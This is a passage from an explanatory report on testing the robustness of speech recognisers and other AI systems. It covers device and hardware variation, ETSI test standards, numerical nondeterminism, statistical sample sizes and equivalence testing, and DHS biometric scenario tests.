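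The 18.65% also depends heavily on one English speaker, who wore the glasses and had an error rate of 15.06% on them, 21.21% on the Owl and 39.06% on the ReSpeaker. That person spoke 15% of the words but, going by the published rates and word counts, accounts for about half of the gap between the ReSpeaker and the Owl. The ReSpeaker did worst in five of Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' six speaker groups, so it is probably the weakest of the three devices for this task. But with eleven speakers and 65 minutes of audio, the size of its disadvantage is very uncertain.

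Wearing a microphone close to the mouth usually reduced errors. For the German speakers, who all wore the glasses, the error rate was 8.71% on the glasses and 12.22% on the Owl. The Vietnamese speaker also wore the glasses but had a higher error rate on them (26.25%) than on either of the other devices.

### Cameras and scanners

Cameras differ in their lenses, resolution and how they reproduce colour, and phones also sharpen, brighten and compress a picture before saving it. Medical scanners differ in similar ways. A laboratory can put one glass slide of tissue through five scanners, but it can't justify giving a patient five X-rays just to compare machines. Comparisons of X-ray machines therefore tend to involve different patients, and a difference in results may come from the patients rather than the machines.

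A 2018 study of eye scans, *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, shows one way around this. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues built a system that recommends how urgently a patient should see a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on scans from the type of machine used for training, but 46.6% on scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine. The system uses one network to map the tissues in the scan and another to make a recommendation from the map. When the researchers retrained only the first network, using some scans from the new machine, the error rate on the same 116 patients fell to 3.4%. The earlier errors evidently arose because the first network had not learned what the new machine's images look like, not because the patients were harder to assess.

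To support a claim about devices that a system has never met, developers have to leave some devices out of training. *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection* (2026) sets out five ways of doing this for software that detects voice disorders from smartphone recordings. Developers can train on:

- one phone from each manufacturer, leaving out one manufacturer (Motorola) entirely;
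- each manufacturer's first generation of phones;
- phones launched before 2022;
- every phone except the OnePlus Nord 2, whose microphone is unlike the others;
- phones from one manufacturer only (Xiaomi, whose microphones form the most distinctive group).

In each case, the test uses phones left out of training. The split by launch date most closely matches actual use in a clinic whose patients will keep buying new phones. A random split, as in cross-validation, would put recordings from every phone model in both training and test data.

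### ETSI's test for voice assistants

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, publishes a detailed procedure for testing complete devices, *Methods and procedures for evaluating performance of voice-controlled devices and functions* (TS 103 504, 2026). The procedure, which ETSI revised in July, applies to smart speakers, soundbars and other assistants that people address from across a room.

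The "talker" is usually an artificial head and torso with a loudspeaker in its mouth, which plays recorded commands. ETSI recommends at least ten voices and requires a balance of men and women. Real people can replace the artificial head if a tester suspects that the recordings were in the device's training data. In quiet conditions, the voice is about 92 dB just in front of the lips. The tester raises it by 0.3 dB for every decibel of noise above 50 dB, up to a total increase of 8 dB.

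This imitates only the loudness part of the Lombard effect. A tester can capture the rest by playing noise through people's headphones while recording their voices. ETSI recommends this but does not require it. It also advises keeping each evaluation to one dialect, which makes devices easier to compare. A manufacturer can therefore follow the procedure with ten speakers who share one accent, so a buyer with customers in both Glasgow and London should ask for separate results for each.

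The standard room is a furnished kitchen and living area of 70 to 90 cubic metres. The device stands on a television cabinet, on a table in the middle of the room, or on a kitchen counter, partly hidden by a cupboard. The talker sits on the sofa or stands by the sink or in a corner. This gives nine combinations, with the talker 1.3 to 5.2 metres from the device. In four of them, the distance is less than 2 metres, where ETSI's own definition of "far talk" begins. The tester also turns the device 120 degrees at a time, unless it has a fixed orientation.

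Loudspeakers play the sounds of a running tap, a refrigerator fan and another person talking, first separately and then together. In the more reverberant of the two fully specified room settings, the tap reaches the device at 59 dB, the fan at 39 dB and the other person at 60 dB. In another test, the device plays music and the talker has to interrupt it. A laboratory can also simulate the room, test inside a car, or use recordings of louder places, such as a bathroom with a hairdryer running.

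ETSI's measures include how often the device misses its wake word and how often it wakes by mistake during 24 hours of other speech, such as talk radio. Testers can calculate the word error rate only if they have access to the device's transcripts. They also measure response time and rate whether the device carries out the task, on a scale from +2 (done without extra commands) to −2 (the device did something else and the user could not cancel it).

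The task completion rate counts every score above zero as a success and all others as failures. Two devices can therefore have the same 90% completion rate even if one does nothing when it fails and the other makes unwanted phone calls. ETSI recommends reporting the scores as a histogram, which would show this difference.

TS 103 504 sets no pass levels. Its chapter on performance requirements is one sentence long and leaves them "open for further study". A seller can truthfully advertise that it tested a device under the specification even if the results were terrible, so buyers have to ask for the results and set their own limits.

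ETSI requires a third room setting for the test of mistaken activations at home, but gives no reverberation times for it and marks its noise levels "TBD". It also describes the setting as having low reverberation in one passage and high reverberation in another. Two laboratories could therefore follow the instructions and test in quite different rooms.

ETSI also allows offline tests, in which a measurement microphone records the test sounds and a computer feeds the recordings directly to the software. This is convenient for developers, but it bypasses the product's own microphones, so the results cannot support a claim about the device as a whole.

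### Recreating a noisy place around a device

ETSI has two methods for reproducing the noise of a real café or street in a laboratory. The older is ES 202 396-1, which ETSI (2026) also updated in July. An engineer records the noise with an artificial head that has a microphone in each ear. In the laboratory, two loudspeakers on the left play the left ear's recording, two on the right play the right ear's, and a subwoofer adds the lowest pitches. Filters correct for the loudspeakers and the room.

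ETSI chose this arrangement because it is fairly cheap and works in an ordinary office. A more realistic system needs about 200 loudspeakers in a typical cinema. But with ETSI's arrangement, each ear of an artificial head in the laboratory also picks up the loudspeakers on the other side. In rooms without echo, the reproduced sound is accurate only in a small area. This is a problem for devices that use differences between several microphones to separate a voice from noise.

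The newer method, TS 103 224, is for such devices. ETSI's *A sound field reproduction method for terminal testing* (2026) describes how eight microphones record the noise around the place where the device will be. The engineer then sets up the same microphones in the laboratory, surrounded by eight loudspeakers, and measures how each loudspeaker sounds at each microphone. A computer uses these 64 measurements to calculate what each loudspeaker has to play so that the combined sound at each microphone matches the original. Finally, the engineer replaces the microphones with the device.

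The match is best at the eight points. Between two of them, it is reliable only up to a frequency of about

c / (2 × d),

where c is the speed of sound and d is the distance between the points. With d = 10 cm and sound travelling at 343 metres per second, the limit is about 1,700 Hz. Where the microphones are closer together, it is about 3,000 Hz. If one of a phone's microphones lies between the points, the rig may reproduce the rumble of a lorry accurately at that spot but be less accurate for hissing water.

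In a validation reported by ETSI, engineers placed three mobile phones in a noisy sound field, measured the speech quality of the outgoing call, and repeated the measurements in recreations of that sound field in other rooms. With the phones in the normal position at the head, overall quality scores in the original and recreated sound fields had correlations of 98.9% to 99.6% across four rooms. In hands-free use, the correlations ranged from 86.6% to 98.4% across three rooms.

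These are good results, but the "original" sound field also came from eight loudspeakers in a reverberant room, rather than from a street or café. The validation therefore shows that the method can copy one artificial sound field into another room. The scores estimated how good the speech would sound to people, and a recogniser may respond differently to the same flaws.

Laboratory playback tests cannot reproduce some conditions of real use. Wind noise comes from turbulent air at the microphone, which a loudspeaker cannot produce. An artificial head cannot reproduce the way users walk around, cover a microphone with a hand or rephrase a command after the device misunderstands it. New devices tested in a laboratory also lack the dust that collects in microphone openings during use.

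The artificial head is least realistic when it faces away from the device. ETSI compared two such heads with measurements of human speech and found the largest differences behind the head and at high frequencies. In the standard room, the most distant talker stands at the sink, 5.2 metres from the device and with their back almost directly to it, so the test is probably least accurate where users are most likely to have trouble.

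### Why the same recording can give different answers

Two machines running the same neural network on identical recordings may produce different text because computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. Developers often choose formats with fewer digits because these use less memory and run faster.

One common format, bf16, uses 16 bits per number and keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. In bf16, 256 + 1 therefore gives 256, because 257 does not exist and the computer rounds it down. This makes the order of additions matter:

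(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

The older fp16 format also has 16 bits. It rounds more finely than bf16 but cannot represent numbers above 65,504, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains. Formats with 8 or 4 bits, such as fp8, int8 and int4, are coarser still. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, although developers usually rescale small groups of numbers to make better use of them. In 32-bit fp32, both sums above give 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that higher precision reduces such differences but cannot rule them out.

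A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and a graphics chip (GPU) speeds this up by splitting each list into parts and adding them at the same time. How it splits them depends on the chip and the software. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated runs on one chip usually give the same result, but two generations of chips are not guaranteed to add the numbers in the same order. NVIDIA's chip generations also differ in how they round inside their matrix units, and the company does not document the details.

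Other customers' requests can also affect the result. A hosting company processes several requests together in a batch to save time, and the size of the batch can change how the chip splits its sums. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting small differences build up through the network's layers until they alter the text. The same recording could therefore produce one transcript at noon, when the server is busy, and a different one at midnight.

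The differences are usually too small to matter. But language models and many speech recognisers write their output piece by piece, and sometimes the two best candidates for the next piece have almost equal scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a tiny rounding difference can then reverse their order, after which the rest of the text may change. In a transcript, "ladder" might become "letter", but the recogniser would probably return to the same words soon afterwards because it still has to match the sound. A chatbot has no recording to match, so the rest of its answer could be entirely different.

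### One model on different chips and hosts

Most of the measurements concern language models, so they are better evidence about a voice agent's replies than about its transcripts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type and number of GPUs and the batch size changed the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model ran in bf16 and always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling was not the cause. Reasoning models write long answers, which gives an early difference more time to grow.

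An average score can stay the same while individual answers change, as with the kitchen assistant whose errors moved to ten other commands. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) examines this problem by comparing three number formats and two types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100 and the H100, using language models that generate text differently from most chatbots. The paper warns that the recorded batch size also differed in one of its GPU comparisons, so the GPU may not explain the results. Other hardware comparisons can easily have the same flaw.

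Open models, whose files anyone can download, add another source of variation because many companies host them and may choose different number formats, software and safety filters. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studied a sample of these services and concluded that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is getting. *compar:IA* (2026) reports a similar problem for the French government's site for comparing chatbots, where some hosts may serve versions that use 8 bits or fewer per number without disclosing it.

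*DiFR* (2025) checks a host's settings by comparing its output with that of a reference copy of the model whose settings are known. In a small trial, the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to five public services running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the services differed substantially from one another. The results for the hosting company Groq were consistent with the near-bf16 precision it advertises. A large difference from the reference shows that a host is using different settings, but does not show that its answers are worse.

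Such checks can be cheap. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited 104 services offering 14 open models, with prices for the same model differing by up to a factor of thirty. The audit put 96 questions to each service four times, and the 36,918 calls cost $7.20 in total. One of its tests compares each host's answers with those of other hosts of the same model on the same day. This needs no reference copy, but if most hosts have reduced the model's precision without disclosing it, a host that hasn't will look like the outlier.

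Developers can also prevent some of the variation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* credits He and Thinking Machines Lab with software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, and says that hosting software has begun to adopt it. This stops other customers' requests from affecting the result, but it does not make a 4-bit version of a model equivalent to a 16-bit one.

### Testing again after a change of hardware

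Under ISO/IEC's draft standard on robustness testing, DIS 24029-3, a provider that adapts a neural network to particular hardware, with a different number format or different software, should test whether the system still meets the thresholds from its earlier validation. The assessment has to consider, where applicable, changes in the arithmetic of each operation and in the order of calculations.

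The draft uses "should" for carrying out the test and "shall" for what the test has to take into account. In ISO standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so a provider could apparently skip the test and still conform, as long as it met the draft's other requirements. A buyer that wants the test should require it in the contract.

Testing a speech recogniser on new chips is simple because the input can stay exactly the same. Suppose a provider transcribes 1,000 saved recordings on its old chips and again on its new ones, and 40 transcripts differ. The provider also needs a second run on the old chips, since batching alone can cause differences. If 6 transcripts differ between the two old-chip runs, the new chips probably account for most of the 40. The provider should then compare the error rates and read the changed transcripts, because a changed comma matters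 much less than a changed drug dose. The recordings should include noisy speech and strong accents, where close calls between two words are likely to be more common.

The rule assumes that the provider knows about the change. A company that builds a voice agent on a rented model may not know when its host switches chips or runs the model at lower numerical precision. The draft's regular checks on real-use data may not reveal the cause of a change in accuracy, since the callers and their background noise change too. Sending the host the same saved recordings every week would avoid that problem.

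## How much data a claim of robustness needs

When a tester runs the same recordings on two chips, only the chip changes. Sellers usually claim much more than such a test could support. A claim such as "Works equally well for all accents, in noise, on any phone" covers people, places and equipment, but it doesn't list the accents, give a noise level or specify how large a difference in accuracy still counts as "equally well". *Best Practice* (2026), guidance on testing language models from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they measure, and to state what they leave out.

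For a claim of robustness, this means naming a group, a condition, a measure, a limit and a confidence level. A pharmacy choosing software for its telephone orders might write:

| Group | Condition | Measure | Limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 14 named accents | Quiet room, standard phone | Word error rate | At most 12% | 95% |
| Each of the 14 accents | Street noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB | Rise in word error rate from the quiet room | At most 4 points | 95% |
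| Each of the 14 accents | Five other named phones | Difference in word error rate from the standard phone | At most 3 points either way | 95% |
| Each of the 14 accents | All six phones, with street noise | Share of medicine names wrong | At most 5% | 99% |

The claim now covers six phones instead of "any phone". To claim "any phone", the seller would have to test a random sample of models. If one model in ten ruins the recognition, a random sample of six has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of including none of the bad models. The seller would need to test 29 models to bring that chance below 5%.

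### Three kinds of test data

ISO's draft standard, DIS 24029-3, describes three types of dataset:

- A common dataset is an ordinary collection that resembles expected use, such as 1,000 calls to the pharmacy. Testers often apply changes to it automatically, for instance by adding noise.
- Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs. Each normal example has an abnormal partner that differs only in the property under test, as when two phones record the same sentence at the same moment.
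- Set-level contrastive data are two separate collections, such as calls from Australians and calls from Scots. They can differ in size and source, but the property under test should be the main difference between them.

Pairs need fewer people because some voices are hard to transcribe on any phone, and a comparison within each person removes that variation. For two measurements A and B,

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

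Suppose error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 points on each phone, and a speaker's rates on the two phones have a correlation of 0.8. The difference in error rate between the phones has a variance of 100 + 100 − 160 = 40 if the same speaker uses both, but 200 if two unrelated speakers use one each. Recording 25 people on both phones therefore measures the average difference as precisely as recording 125 people on one phone and another 125 on the other.

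The same applies when two AI systems answer the same questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. He calculates that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but his own figures give a half. By his calculation, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the models. With the corrected variance, it needs about 730.

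Accents are harder to test than phones, because few people have two native accents. A comparison of accents normally needs two sets of speakers.

### Why speakers count for more than utterances

Miller's calculation assumes independent questions. A thousand utterances from 20 people are not independent, because a recogniser that struggles with someone's first sentence will probably struggle with the next 49. The design effect measures how much information this costs. With m utterances per speaker and a correlation of ρ between utterances from the same speaker,

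design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 utterances, 50 from each of 20 speakers, and results from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect, the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the measured accuracy, is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 1,000 utterances therefore estimate accuracy about as precisely as 1,000 / 5.9, or 170, independent ones.

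| Speakers | Utterances per speaker | Total utterances | Design effect | Equivalent independent utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 5.9 | about 170 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 50.9 | about 196 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.4 | about 714 |

Collecting ten times as much speech from the same 20 people adds almost no information, because their recordings can't provide more than 200 independent utterances would, however long they talk.

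Ignoring correlation between utterances makes results look too certain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated two recognisers with true error rates of 10.0% and 9.5%. When utterances came in blocks of 30 with a correlation of 0.1 within each block, the usual 95% intervals contained the true difference only 69% of the time.

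Their remedy is to resample whole speakers. A computer draws speakers at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original set, and recalculates the result. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the simulation, these intervals contained the true difference 95% of the time.

Liu and Peng also compared two real recognisers on the AMI meeting recordings. The usual interval for the improvement was 1.67 to 1.94 points, and the corrected one was 1.51 to 2.09. Both intervals exclude zero, but an improvement of 0.2 points would have looked significant only with the usual method. Going by the published standard errors, the 25,741 utterances provide only about as much information as 5,000 independent ones.

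*How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) describes resampling by speaker as standard practice, but *Beyond Word Error Rate*, the test of dictation software, resamples clips instead and notes that its intervals cover variation between messages, not speakers. For datasets without speaker labels, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) proposes estimating which utterances belong together before resampling.

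Tests of language models have the same problem when several questions concern one passage. Miller found that accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations of language models understate standard errors by 40% to 60%, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

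The right interval also depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. A difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider range, because the interval for the wider range also has to allow for the choice of questions. A pharmacy needs this wider interval because its callers are not in any test set.

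Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers in each group:

n = 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²,

where δ is the gap the tester wants to detect, σ is the standard deviation between speakers, and the two z values depend on the chosen confidence and the chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15, they arrive at about 35 speakers per group. (That fits a two-sided test. The one-sided test they describe would need about 28.) Detecting a 3-point gap takes about 390.

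Beck and colleagues' call-centre benchmark has 10 to 16 speakers per accent. If the standard deviation between speakers is 5 points, comparing two groups of ten can reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more. All twelve recognisers had difficulty with the Canadian speakers, but this is weak evidence about other Canadians because every recogniser transcribed the same ten people.

Herron and colleagues also recommend averaging within each speaker first, so that talkative people do not dominate the result. Suppose nine people each supply 10 utterances with a 5% error rate, and a tenth person supplies 110 with a 25% error rate. If the utterances are equally long, the pooled error rate is 16%, but the mean of the ten speakers' rates is 7%.

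### "No significant difference"

Suppose a seller tests a speech recogniser on ten Americans and ten Scots, finds error rates of 9% and 13%, and reports "no significant difference between accents". The 95% interval for the gap might run from −3 to 11 percentage points, so the recogniser could be equally accurate for both groups or make more than twice as many errors on Scots. With so few speakers, the test would probably have missed even a serious gap.

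Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. It can also be built into a definition of fairness. Herron and colleagues call a recogniser fair to a group if the group's error rate shows no statistically significant difference from the average. They acknowledge that small groups produce statistically insignificant results, but under their definition almost any recogniser would count as fair to a group with three speakers.

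An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person claiming equality. The tester chooses a margin, such as 3 points, before seeing the data and checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual version, which uses two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. This amounts to checking a 90% interval. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses a 95% interval, which is stricter.

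A non-inferiority test checks only one direction: whether the group does worse by more than the margin. This is often what a buyer needs, since Scottish callers lose nothing if the recogniser understands them better than others. With a 3-point margin and the stricter interval, four results are possible:

| 95% interval for the extra errors on Scots | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? | Meaning |
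|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 11 points | No | No | The test was too small to settle the matter |
| −1 to 2 points | No | Yes | Any disadvantage is within the margin |
| 1 to 2 points | Yes | Yes | There is a disadvantage, but it is within the margin |
| 4 to 9 points | Yes | No | The disadvantage exceeds the margin |

Showing that a recogniser is nearly as accurate on one accent as on another takes many speakers. If the standard deviation between speakers is 10 points, Lakens' table gives 191 speakers per accent for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 3 points, and 429 for a margin of 2 points. Both figures assume that the recogniser really is equally accurate on both accents. A non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin needs about 138 speakers per accent, but about 310 if the true error rate is one point higher for the Scottish speakers. With the paired phones described earlier,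 about 40 speakers would be enough to confirm equivalence within 3 points. For comparison, Beck and colleagues' whole benchmark has 156 speakers.

ISO's draft rule on performance drops lacks this safeguard, since it compares only the measured drop with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 points, the true drop is 4 and the standard error is 2. The system will pass 31% of the time, and a seller who tests it on three separate samples has a 67% chance of at least one pass. If the rule required the upper end of a 90% interval to be below 3 points, the system would pass a single test less than 2% of the time.

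Checking performance after deployment is harder because nobody has transcribed the calls. *Suitability Filter* (2025) proposes a non-inferiority test for classifiers. The test estimates how likely each output is to be correct, then compares the average on users' data with the average on test data. The result depends on whether those estimates stay accurate in the new conditions, which is partly what the tester is trying to find out.

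### Average, gap and worst group

Sellers can summarise results for many accents by the average error rate, the gap between the best and worst accents, or the rate for the worst accent. Beck and colleagues' results show how the choice can change the ranking:

| Recogniser | Average | Best accent | Worst accent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal | 10.0% | 5.4% | 14.3% | 8.9 points |
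| NVIDIA's Canary-1B v2 | 11.2% | 6.6% | 14.9% | 8.3 points |
| Kyutai STT | 11.3% | 5.9% | 16.5% | 10.6 points |

Phi-4 has a lower error rate than Canary on all 14 accents, but Canary has the smaller gap, so a buyer who chose between them by the gap alone would get the less accurate one. Herron and colleagues describe a common version of the gap that divides by the recogniser's overall error rate, which makes Canary look even better. The average can hide poor results on a single accent. Canary and Kyutai have almost the same average, but Kyutai's error rate on its worst accent is 1.6 points higher than Canary's.

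The worst group's error rate is the best basis for a promise to all customers, but it is also the easiest to misread. Suppose a recogniser has a true error rate of 10% on all 14 accents, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. On average, the highest estimate will be about 12.6% and the lowest about 7.4%, a gap of about 5 points due entirely to chance. A report should therefore give an interval and the number of speakers for each group.

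Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech research, describes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups a tester flags. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing AI models, applies such corrections to every comparison, including any the user might prefer not to report. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses resampling to calculate bounds on the disparities of many groups at once, so an auditor can flag some groups and certify others.

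Flagging a disparity and certifying robustness require different evidence. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) scores each group's disparity by the distance between zero and the nearest end of its confidence interval. A disparity with an interval of 2 to 9 points scores 2, and one with an interval of −1 to 12 scores zero because the interval includes zero. This keeps auditors from pursuing differences that may be due to chance. But a seller could lower the score by testing fewer people, which widens the interval, so a zero should never count as a pass.

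To support a claim that every accent meets the limit, a product has to pass 14 separate tests. This protects the buyer, but a good product can easily fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the samples are independent, it has only a 4% chance of passing all 14. Raising that to 80% requires a 98.4% chance on each test, and therefore many more speakers per accent.

Excluding unusual speakers can also make such a claim look stronger than it is. Herron and colleagues excluded people whose error rates were more than three standard deviations from the mean, because one unusual voice can distort a small group's average. That makes sense for studying an accent, but when the claim is that a product "works for everyone", it excludes the people for whom the product works worst.

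### Combinations of conditions

Fourteen accents, 6 phones and 5 noise levels make 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 combinations. Software engineers shorten such lists by testing every pair of values together at least once, instead of every combination. Pairing every accent with every phone takes at least 14 × 6 = 84 tests. Those 84 can also cover every pairing with a noise level if the tester rotates the noise levels through them.

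This plan leaves out 336 of the 420 combinations, so it can miss problems that occur only when three conditions combine. Suppose one phone's noise suppression reaches full strength only in the loudest noise, where it removes consonants that matter in Scottish speech. The plan includes every pair of these conditions, but has only a one in five chance of including all three together.

Figures from ordinary software give some idea of the risk. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* reports that about 40% of one web server's failures depended on a single value and another 30% on a combination of two. Combinations of up to three accounted for almost 90%, so testing all pairs would have missed roughly 30% of the failures. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* puts the practical maximum for such combinations at six factors. It describes a fatal crash in a car's autonomous mode that involved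 four: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. It also cites a driving study in which testing all three-way combinations found every type of fault, while random testing did not always.

A speech recogniser is different because a tester wants to know its error rate, and one recording per combination cannot measure that. In the 84-test plan, each accent also occurs with each phone at only one noise level. If the Scots do badly on one phone, the tester cannot separate the effect of the phone from that of the noise. The tester can use the plan to find suspicious combinations with little testing, but those combinations then need a proper test.

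Testing all 420 combinations takes 490 speakers, because pairing applies here too. At 35 speakers per combination, the test needs 14,700 sets of results. Six phones can record a person at the same time, and the tester can repeat the session at five noise levels, so each speaker supplies 30 sets. Adding the noise by computer would avoid the repeated sessions, but the recordings would not capture how people raise their voices in noise.

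Statistical modelling can reduce the number of recordings further. A mixed-effects model estimates the effects of accent, phone and noise from all the results, while allowing for differences between individual speakers. NIST found that when the assumptions of mixed-effects models held, they gave narrower intervals for language models. In speech, one assumption might be that no important three-way effect exists, which a plan with only 84 combinations cannot properly check.

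When testers can't test every combination of conditions, they have to choose combinations by risk. ISO's draft describes finding these either by breaking the domain of use down into its conditions or by working back from failures in real use. NIST offers a tool that identifies which combinations existing tests have missed.

The risk from a combination depends on both how often it occurs and how often the software makes errors in it. Suppose 10% of the pharmacy's calls come from a common combination in which the software gets 6% of medicine names wrong, and 0.5% come from a rare one in which it gets 40% wrong. In 10,000 calls with one medicine name each, the common combination produces 60 errors and the rare one 20. A tester who considered only total errors would ignore the rare combination, although the software is almost seven times as likely to get the medicine wrong for each of those callers.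 A sensible plan would include both, along with a few random combinations in case the tester has misjudged the risks. To calculate the overall average, the tester then has to weight each combination's result by its share of real calls.

### Justifying the limits

ISO's draft leaves the thresholds to the provider, but requires it to justify them in writing, drawing on existing knowledge and good practice. (The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to test against thresholds they have set in advance.)

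Other fields have conventions for deciding when two things count as equivalent, but these do not transfer easily to speech recognition. Tomek and colleagues give the example of drug testing, where two versions of a medicine count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 to 1.25. That range was not chosen for speech recognition, where an upper limit of 1.25 would allow a 4% error rate to rise to 5% and a 40% error rate to rise to 50%.

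Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better basis for choosing a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably test. That effect is about 0.41 standard deviations with 100 people per group and about 0.83 with 25. Applied to sellers, this rule would reward them for testing fewer people, because a smaller sample would give them a wider margin.

The consequences of errors are a better guide. If the pharmacy takes 1,000 orders a day and its staff have time to correct 50, the software can get at most 5% of orders wrong. The pharmacy should apply that limit to each accent separately. Otherwise the software could get 20% of a small group's orders wrong while its overall error rate stayed below 5%.

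A margin also has to be larger than the variation in the measurement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checks this by comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. Someone testing speech recognition can transcribe the same recordings twice and have two people each write the reference text. Beck and colleagues' extra scoring rules alone changed error rates by about one point, so a margin of half a point would mean little unless every result came from the same scoring program.

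Testing for rare but dangerous errors takes the most data. If a test of n independent orders finds no wrong doses, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 / n. Showing that fewer than one order in 1,000 has a wrong dose therefore takes about 3,000 orders with no wrong doses. With the design effect of 5.9 calculated earlier, it takes about 17,700 orders from about 350 people. A pharmacy that cannot run a test that large should have its staff confirm every dose with the caller, rather than accept a higher error rate so that a smaller test is enough.

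## Laboratory, scenario and field tests

A pharmacy can test its telephone software on 3,000 recorded orders to measure how often the software handles them correctly, but this won't show how callers react to its mistakes. Callers may repeat the medicine's name more slowly, agree to a wrong order because they are in a hurry, or hang up. To observe these reactions, testers need people to use the complete system, either in a staged setting or in real calls to the pharmacy.

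### Three levels of test

Biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or irises, has the clearest names for these levels. Its standard for measuring error rates and speed is ISO/IEC 19795. NIST's *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting* lists three types of test under this standard: technology, scenario and operational.

A technology test runs algorithms on stored samples, such as a collection of passport photographs. In a scenario test, people use a complete system in a staged setting, and it captures their faces on the spot. ISO/IEC (2007) defines both in Part 2 of the standard. An operational test, or field test, takes place where the system is in use, with its actual users. ISO/IEC (2012) covers operational tests in Part 6, which was marked for revision in March 2026.

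| | Technology test | Scenario test | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy example | Stored recordings of orders | Volunteers phone in assigned orders from a mock kitchen | Customers' own calls |
| Does the tester know the right answer? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Can rival systems get the same input? | Yes | Roughly | Rarely |
| Does it include how users behave? | No | Partly | Yes |
| What it can establish | Which algorithm is better on these data | Whether the complete system works with people | How well it works at this site, at this time |

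A technology test also doesn't count cases where the device fails to capture a usable sample. If a camera gets usable pictures of 95 out of 100 travellers and the algorithm identifies all 95, the algorithm scores 100% on the stored pictures, but the checkpoint identifies only 95% of travellers.

### A mock checkpoint in Maryland

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a series of scenario tests, the Biometric Technology Rallies, at a site in Maryland. In the first, in March 2018, 364 people went through a mock security checkpoint with face and iris scanners. They completed 4,368 trials of individual systems, or 12 each, according to Biometric Update's *DHS 'very pleased' with Biometric Technology Rally, results will drive future R&D*. The volunteers have no training and the devices have no attendant, so people have to work out where to stand and look.

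The 2019 rally paired 14 capture systems with 15 matching algorithms. Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for fast processing* reports that four of the algorithms had a 100% identification rate with pictures from the same capture system. The capture systems varied more. According to Defense Daily, only seven of the 14 averaged less than five seconds per person, and only five satisfied more than 95% of the volunteers. Volunteers gave their ratings on the way out by pressing one of four buttons, from very happy to very unhappy. Testing the algorithms on stored pictures would not have revealed which capture systems were slow or left volunteers dissatisfied.

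At the 2022 Biometric Technology Rally, volunteers arrived in small groups, and the cameras had to photograph those who had agreed to take part while ignoring bystanders. Over 11 days, 575 people representing 54 countries tried 40 combinations of four camera systems and ten algorithms, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. Defense Daily's *DHS Testing Shows Effectiveness Of Facial Capture, Recognition With Small Groups* reports that the best combination identified more than 97% of people and took under two seconds for each.

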